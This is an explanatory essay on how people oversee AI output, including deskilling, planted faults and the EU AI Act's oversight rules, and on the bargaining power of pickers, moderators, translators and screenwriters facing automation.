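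Bainbridge warned against raising a machine's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. This objection is stronger for a control room, where an operator may have to act on a reading at once, than for a reviewer who knows that some changes are tests. Distrust could still make the reviewer overrule more good changes, which would quickly cancel the benefit, as in the arithmetic above.

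Planted faults also let an employer measure a reviewer's detection rate, which is otherwise very hard to do. If she catches 30 of 50 planted faults, her rate is about 60 percent. If only one change in 1,000 has a natural fault, she would have to review 50,000 changes to encounter 50, and her employer would hear only about the missed faults that caused trouble. Taylor advises companies to test whether people can still detect errors instead of looking only at the quality of the output.

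A company can also concentrate the checks where faults are most likely. Bastani and Cachon argue that an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is easier to oversee than one that is equally reliable everywhere. Suppose ten of 1,000 changes are faulty, and eight of those are among the 100 changes that affect logins and payments. The fault rate there is 8 percent, so a reward of $1.25 is enough to make checking worthwhile. The other 900 changes contain two faults, which the company might decide to let through.

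To keep skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Rotating engineers between writing and reviewing would serve the same purpose and limit the hours anyone spends on approvals, but the work would take longer. If a change takes one hour with AI and three hours without it, an engineer who writes one change in ten by hand needs 12 hours for ten changes instead of 10 hours.

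The benefit of practising without AI is much less certain. Singh and colleagues list AI-free settings and a minimum number of unaided cases among the methods that institutions use, but don't estimate their effects. The Polish endoscopists did an average of 34 unassisted examinations each in the three months after the AI arrived, and their detection rate still fell. They may have had too little practice, practice that alternates with AI may not protect skills, or the fall may have had another cause. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Mori says that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." In the model by Siderius and colleagues, training that makes lost skills easier to relearn can also make people less careful, because they expect to catch up later.

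### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or evaluate workers' performance, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the system's decisions, and stop it. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

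The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems to start complying. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't cover ordinary code review unless the program is part of a high-risk system.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors worked through six cases after 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned worse than those who received correct advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must detect errors, so a company could give them training, a clear display and a stop button without finding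 out how many errors they catch.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. If each misses 40 percent of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 16 percent. But both are checking a match that the same machine proposed, so they will tend to be wrong about the same faces.

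## What bargaining power the remaining workers have

An employer may need a person to check a machine's output and still pay that person badly. Economists who treat pay as a bargain start from what each side would do if they failed to agree. The worker would take her next best job. The employer would hire someone else, use a machine or leave the work undone. These fallbacks are their outside options, and in the standard model they determine the wage:

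*wage = worker's outside option + her share × (what the employer would lose without her − her outside option)*

The part in brackets is what the two sides together gain from a deal. Her share of it, between 0 and 1, depends on things like who can hold out longer. Her worker rent is what she earns above her outside option.

Suppose a moderator who reads Hausa could earn $10 an hour in a call center. Her decisions are worth $30 an hour to the platform, which has nobody else to make them. If she and the platform split the $20 difference evenly, she earns $20 an hour. The table shows how different changes would affect her wage.

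| What changes | Her outside option | Platform's loss without her | Her wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| Software does the rest of the process, and everything waits for her | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| A contractor abroad can do work worth $26 for $12 | $10 | $16 | $13 |
| A model can do work worth $20 for $4 | $10 | $14 | $12 |
| Displaced colleagues push down call center pay | $8 | $30 | $19 |

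Automation can bring several of these changes at once. If software raises the value of her work to $50 an hour, but a model can soon do $42 worth of it for $4, the platform would lose only $12 an hour without her. Her wage would be $11 an hour, though she produces more than when she earned $20.

The employer's loss also depends on how many people walk out. Suppose a warehouse picker could earn $19 an hour elsewhere, and replacing her would cost Amazon $19 an hour in wages plus $2 for hiring and training. If they split the $2 difference evenly, she earns $20. But Amazon can't replace all the pickers in a building on the same day, so if they all went on strike, the robots would bring shelves to empty stations. If each item earns the company 50 cents, a picker who handles 350 items an hour costs it $175 for every hour she strikes. A picker who walked to the shelves and handled 100 items an hour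 would have cost it $50. So the robots that sped up the job may also have made a strike more expensive, unless Amazon can ship the orders from another warehouse.

### Essential workers and cheap ones

Alfred Marshall asked in *Principles of Economics* (1890) when a group of workers can raise its pay without losing many jobs. His example was plasterers, because nobody could build a house without them and their wages were a small part of its cost. The group does best if its work is essential and hard to replace, if customers keep buying when the price rises, and if its pay is a small part of total cost. It also helps if the suppliers of everything else have to accept lower prices. John Hicks turned these conditions into a formula in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). If the price of the other inputs stays the same, it simplifies to

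*percentage of jobs lost when pay rises by 1 percent = (1 − s) × σ + s × η*

In the formula, *s* is the workers' share of total cost, σ (sigma) is how easily the employer can replace them with other inputs, and η (eta) is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The table applies the formula to a 10 percent raise, with η at 1.5.

| Workers' share of cost | Hard to replace (σ = 0.2) | Easy to replace (σ = 3) |
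|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.7 percent of jobs lost | 29 percent lost |
| 60 percent | 9.8 percent lost | 21 percent lost |

Plasterers have more bargaining power because their wages are a small part of the cost of a building. Hicks showed that a small share of the cost helps workers only when customers can switch to another product more easily than the employer can replace them, so it doesn't help people who are easy to replace.

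Moderators' pay is a small part of what a social media company spends, which by Marshall's reasoning should put them in a strong position. But models now handle much of their work, and contractors abroad can do more of it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) reports that some outsourced moderators in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, compared with about £2,000 in Britain. Moderators who work in rare languages and specialists in serious crimes are harder to replace.

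Post-editing also costs little compared with launching a product or signing a contract. But a client can hire a freelancer almost anywhere, and can often publish the machine's draft unchecked. Pickers account for more of the cost of an order, but their work has to be done in the warehouse, and robots are still slow at it. By these conditions, pickers should have the most power if they act together, followed by moderators and then post-editors. A picker acting alone has very little, since most adults could do her job.

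No pay figures test this ranking directly. The gains each group has won are a rougher test, because they also depend on the law and on how well people organize.

### Machines aimed at well-paid tasks

Employers choose which tasks to automate, and they save the most on tasks whose workers earn rents, meaning pay above the base wage for their skills. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) adds this to the task model. In this version, workers with the same skills earn the base wage in some tasks and more in others, for example because of a union contract or because an employer pays extra so that people work hard without supervision. Higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant work doesn't count as a rent.

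Suppose two tasks need the same skill, but one pays the base wage of $20 an hour and the other pays $27. A machine could do an hour's work on either for $24. The employer automates the $27 task and saves $3, while the worker moves to a $20 job and loses $7. The loss is larger than the saving because the machine uses $24 of resources to replace an hour of labor worth $20 elsewhere. Without the $7 rent above the base wage, the employer would have left the task with the worker.

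Automation lowers the wages of a group of workers in two ways. It reduces demand for them, which lowers their base wage, and it moves some of them out of jobs that paid more than the base wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second effect rent dissipation.

To estimate the second effect, they compared 500 groups of Americans, defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country, from 1980 to 2016. Relative wages fell by almost 20 percent in groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks to automation. About 15 points of this came from the base wage and most of the rest from lost rents.

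The two can be separated because the losses within each group were uneven. For the same 10-point loss of tasks, pay fell by about 16 percent near the bottom of a group and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, it fell by about as much as at the bottom. This fits the theory, since people at the bottom have no rents to lose and machines can't do some of the best-paid jobs. Rising demand for skill would normally widen the gap between the best-paid people in each group and the rest instead.

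"Automation and Rent Dissipation" estimates that the jobs people lost to automation paid about 35 percent more than those workers could earn elsewhere, and that losing this extra pay, called rents, explains a fifth of the relative fall in wages among the exposed groups. Automation accounts for 52 percent of the growth in inequality between groups since 1980, and lost rents account for 10 of those 52 points. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent over the period, but moving people out of the better-paid jobs, where they produced more, offset 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

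These figures depend on reading the extra losses higher up the pay scale as lost rents. Unions weakened in the same decades, and well-paid workers without degrees would have lost rents from that even without automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo get a similar pattern after allowing for each group's exposure to manufacturing. When they also allow for how pleasant the jobs were, their estimate of the rent in automated jobs falls from 37 to 28 percent. They assume that only routine tasks were automated, which was more reasonable before 2016 than it is now.

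The model keeps rents fixed, so a worker can't save her job by accepting less. In the example, both sides would be better off with a wage of $22 than with the machine, because the employer would save $5 instead of $3 and the worker would lose $5 instead of $7. If people make deals like this, the employer doesn't buy the machine, but the worker still loses most of her rent.

### A machine that nobody buys

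Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, study how the threat of automation affects wages. In their model, an employer with a vacancy learns each quarter what it would cost to automate the job. If the cost is low enough, it automates, and otherwise it looks for a worker. Most vacancies go to workers, but employers can still automate later if negotiations fail, so workers accept lower wages.

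The Hausa moderator's wage falls from $20 to $12 once a model can do $20 worth of her work for $4, even if the platform never uses the model. A researcher who compared employers that automated with employers that didn't would miss this effect, because wages fall at both.

Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data from 1985 onward. They report that, in the model, removing the threat of automation makes the number of vacancies per unemployed person swing 36 percent less relative to wages. That figure describes changes over booms and slumps, not a 36 percent cut in wages. When labor is scarce, workers would normally win large raises, but employers also become more interested in machines, which holds wages back.

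The threat of automation can also create jobs. An employer that can fall back on a machine risks less by advertising a vacancy and expects to pay lower wages. In 15 American industries from 2001 to 2019, falling computer prices were associated with more vacancies and lower unemployment where more of the work could be automated. That supports the model's account of hiring, though it is a correlation and doesn't measure wages. Job growth is therefore poor evidence that workers have kept their bargaining power.

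### Warehouse quotas and Amazon's unions

Pickers have had more success with state legislatures than with Amazon. California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022. It requires employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and they can't enforce a quota that keeps people from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

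The bathroom rule matters because a stower with a quota of one item every 11 seconds falls 27 items behind during a five-minute bathroom trip. Anway mentions a worker at one robotic warehouse who developed urinary tract infections. In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, finding that it had failed to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the finding and said it had no fixed quotas.

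None of these laws caps the pace. An employer can still ask for 330 items an hour if the quota leaves time for breaks, so the laws remove the worst consequences of a high rate but don't give pickers a say in the rate or a share of the money it brings in. The MIT professor Thomas Kochan, whom Anway cites, recommends involving workers when a company designs the technology, because the important choices are harder to change later. Cabot Bank involved its exceptions clerks at that stage.

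Unions would give pickers a say in their work, but Amazon has so far mostly kept them out. In April 2022, workers at a robotic warehouse on Staten Island, New York, voted 2,654 to 2,131 for a union, the first at an Amazon warehouse in the United States. Amazon challenged the result and refused to negotiate. In 2024 the union joined the Teamsters, a much larger union, and that December they went on strike at several Amazon sites during the busiest weeks of the year, but Amazon still did not negotiate.

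Other votes went against the unions. In July 2024, workers in Coventry, England, fell 28 votes short of forcing Amazon to recognize their union. In February 2025, workers in North Carolina voted 2,447 to 829 against joining one. In January 2025, Amazon announced that it would close all seven of its Quebec warehouses, one of which had unionized the year before, and use outside delivery companies instead. About 1,700 permanent employees lost their jobs. Amazon said the decision was about costs, not the union, but the closure shows that it can replace a whole building's staff if it has time to prepare.

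The conditions therefore correctly imply that pickers acting together can do a lot of damage in a day. They are less useful for predicting what happens over a year, because a large company can move orders to other sites in that time.

### Moderators in Berlin and Nairobi

According to Eurofound, TikTok planned to cut 150 trust and safety jobs and 15 live video jobs in Berlin and give the work to AI or outside contractors. The employees struck on July 23, 2025. Euronews (2025) reports that their union, ver.di, called it the first strike against a social media company in Germany. The employees wanted a collective agreement with severance pay that recognized how hard the work had been, including long exposure to disturbing material. TikTok refused to negotiate one, and the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany* reports that the strikes continued under the slogan "We trained your machines,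 pay us what we deserve!"

According to Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, about 150 people lost their jobs and ver.di ended the dispute without a collective agreement. An arbitration committee set a minimum severance of €17,000, rising with years of service, plus €3,000 for each child and €5,000 for a disability. Some people whose right to live in Germany depended on the job got longer notice.

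German law gives employees at most larger companies a right to a severance plan when the employer makes mass layoffs, and an arbitration board can impose one. The moderators would therefore probably have received at least part of the money without striking. The strike could not cost TikTok much, because the company had already decided it could do without these people. The slogan also points to a weakness in the moderators' position, because a strike could not take back the past decisions that had helped train the software.

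TikTok's plan fits rent dissipation fairly well, since it moved work from its own staff to cheaper contractors as well as to machines. Meta, by contrast, is dropping contractors and keeping its specialists, so low pay alone evidently doesn't protect a job if a machine is much cheaper.

Facebook moderators in Kenya have gone to court. They worked for Sama, a company that Meta had hired. Some told reporters they watched horrific material eight hours a day for about $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The moderators accuse Meta and its partners of human trafficking, unfair dismissal and union busting, among other things, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Sama and Meta have defended their practices.

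Mediation failed in October 2023 after the moderators rejected an offer as too low, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). Two months later, a judge found Meta not in contempt of court for failing to pay people Sama had dismissed. In September 2024, an appeal court ruled that Kenyan courts could hear the case against Meta, which had argued that it was not based in Kenya. The employment court ruled in favor of 187 former moderators in April 2026, after a delay in February, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). That summary does not mention compensation.

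For other moderators, the decision on jurisdiction may matter more than the outcome for these 187. Contracting the work out saves a platform money partly because someone else is legally the employer. If courts hold the platform responsible anyway, it has less reason to use a contractor instead of its own staff. But the moderators have spent more than three years in court over jobs they have already lost, and such lawsuits also give platforms a stronger reason to use software.

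### Freelancers who may not agree on a price

Unlike pickers and most moderators, translators are often freelancers, whom competition law usually treats as businesses, and businesses that agree on a minimum price are a cartel. In 1997 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the International Association of Conference Interpreters had broken the law by setting minimum rates for members' work in the United States. Translators' associations therefore tend to publish surveys of what members charge and let members set their own rates.

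Translators find it hard to resist the lower word rates for post-editing. If a Belgian agency offers €0.06 a word and one translator insists on €0.08, the agency saves €60 on a 3,000-word text by hiring someone who accepts its rate. If every Belgian translator insisted on €0.08, the agency would have to pay it or look abroad, but an agreement among them to do so may be illegal.

The European Commission relaxed its position in September 2022. Under its new guidelines, freelancers without employees may bargain collectively if, for example, they earn at least half their income from one client. The Commission also won't act against freelancers who bargain with a client that has at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million, which should cover the larger translation agencies. But the guidelines don't require agencies to negotiate or stop them from hiring in countries where freelancers haven't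 organized.

Copyright law also gives literary translators in Germany bargaining power, because it treats them as authors. Their associations can negotiate pay rules with publishers, and a translator can ask a court to raise a fee that is too low. In 2009 Germany's highest civil court held that a book translator was entitled to a share of the income from sales above a certain number of copies. Someone who corrects a machine's draft of a novel may not count as an author, so translators who move to post-editing could lose this protection as well as part of their fee.

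### The screenwriters' contracts

The clearest success comes from film and television writing. When writers in the United States went on strike in May 2023, some feared a job much like post-editing, in which a chatbot would write a rough draft and the studio would hire a writer to fix it at a lower rate (Fortune, 2023). Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), asked the studios to keep AI from writing or rewriting scripts. The studios first offered annual meetings about technology, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes, Studios Can Use AI*.

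The Hollywood writers' strike lasted almost five months and stalled production. It ended on September 27, and 99 percent of members who voted approved the contract, according to Louisville Public Media's *Writers union votes to ratify contract ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023).

The contract doesn't ban AI drafts, but WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay can't pay her a rewrite fee, because the contract treats her as the first writer. If a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000, the clause prevents the studio from saving $60,000 on her fee by starting with a free AI draft. The same rule in translation would give the post-editor of the German contract clause €1.70 instead of €1.02.

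Studios have to tell writers when material comes from AI, and they can't require a writer to use AI, though she may choose to if the studio agrees. The minimum fee is for the script, not her hours, so she keeps the time she saves, like a translator who uses machine translation and charges her full rate.

The rule covers only AI material that nobody has published or used before, so a studio might be able to buy the rights to an AI-written novel already on sale and pay for an adaptation. The rule protects the price of a writer's work, but not how many scripts studios order or how many writers they hire.

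The studios gave up less by accepting the clause in 2023 than they would today. Danny Strong, the creator of the series *Dopesick*, told Fortune then that ChatGPT was "a terrible writer," so studios were giving up savings they couldn't yet make. A better test of the writers' bargaining power is whether the clause survived once models had improved and the guild had weakened.

The Writers Guild of America's new contract runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030, and keeps all the AI terms from 2023. Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). There was no strike this time, and the guild was in a much worse position, with fewer jobs for its members and a health fund under strain. Low (2026), in *The WGA Deal's 'Cruelest Cut'*, quotes the writer Marc Guggenheim telling a members' meeting that "they had us over all the barrels." But one of the guild's negotiators said that the studios had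 come ready to talk on the first day, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks*.

The guild gained much less on AI in 2026. Studios that license scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss payment for the writers, but the studios don't have to agree to pay. A columnist in The Ankler had complained that the 2023 deal mostly managed to "kick the AI can down the road," and that criticism still holds for training.

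The money went mainly into health care. The studios will pay at least $280 million in new contributions, according to the WGA's summary of the contract, but members will pay higher premiums and deductibles and need higher earnings to qualify for coverage. Most minimum fees rise by 1.5 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three, a total of about 11 percent.

The number of working writers has dropped. According to WGA figures, about 37 percent fewer series under guild contracts aired in the 2023–24 season, with 1,319 fewer writing jobs. The guild blames the decline of cable television, cuts in streaming and the long strike. WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time* relays a report that 27 percent fewer members of the guild's western branch had any earnings in 2025 than at the peak three years earlier. These figures don't show that either AI or the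 clause caused the drop. But a contract can keep the remaining jobs from getting worse even as their number falls.

Writers fit Marshall's conditions better than any of the three trades. A film can't start without a script, and the script is a small part of the budget. Writers are legally employees, so they can agree on a minimum price, which freelance translators can't do. One contract covers the major studios, so a studio that pays the full fee isn't undercut by a rival paying less. A post-editors' union would lack most of these advantages even if competition law allowed it.

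### When the law requires a person

A law that requires a human decision could give workers some of the power that writers get from their contract. If the law requires a person to help settle complaints to a platform, as the EU's Digital Services Act does, or to oversee a high-risk AI system, a better machine doesn't help the employer manage without workers, because the process has to stop if no one does the job.

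The employer needs a person but not a particular one, so if many people qualify, it can hire whoever costs least. It can also cut the time spent on each decision until the work costs almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 decisions a day need human approval and a reviewer works 400 minutes. At four minutes per decision, the employer needs ten people. At ten seconds, one person can review them all in under three hours, and the law may still count them as human decisions.

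In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm picked out the claims, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, since patients had already had the treatment. Few people could have replaced these licensed doctors, but the requirement for a doctor's decision created hardly any work for them.

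A rule that requires human approval in name only can also leave the reviewer worse off than no rule. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the people who are supposed to catch them. The reviewer takes on that risk, and her employer doesn't need to pay her for it.

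Stronger rules help airline pilots keep their bargaining power. An autopilot flies most of a typical trip, so much of a pilot's job is oversight. But American rules require at least two pilots on every airliner, normally with 1,500 hours of flying experience each, and limit how long they can fly in a day. An airline can't meet these rules with a quick signature or a low-paid newcomer. Median pay for American airline pilots is over $200,000 a year. The rules are only one reason for this, since pilots also have strong unions and can ground the whole fleet, but the rules make it much harder for an airline to prepare for a strike by automating the job.

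Rules like these are expensive, and a regulator can usually justify them only where a mistake could kill people. Content moderation rules could set a minimum time for each complaint or require fluency in the language of the post, which would raise the pay of people who read languages such as Hausa. Either rule would also make each human decision more expensive, so platforms would have a reason to minimize the number of cases that legally need one.
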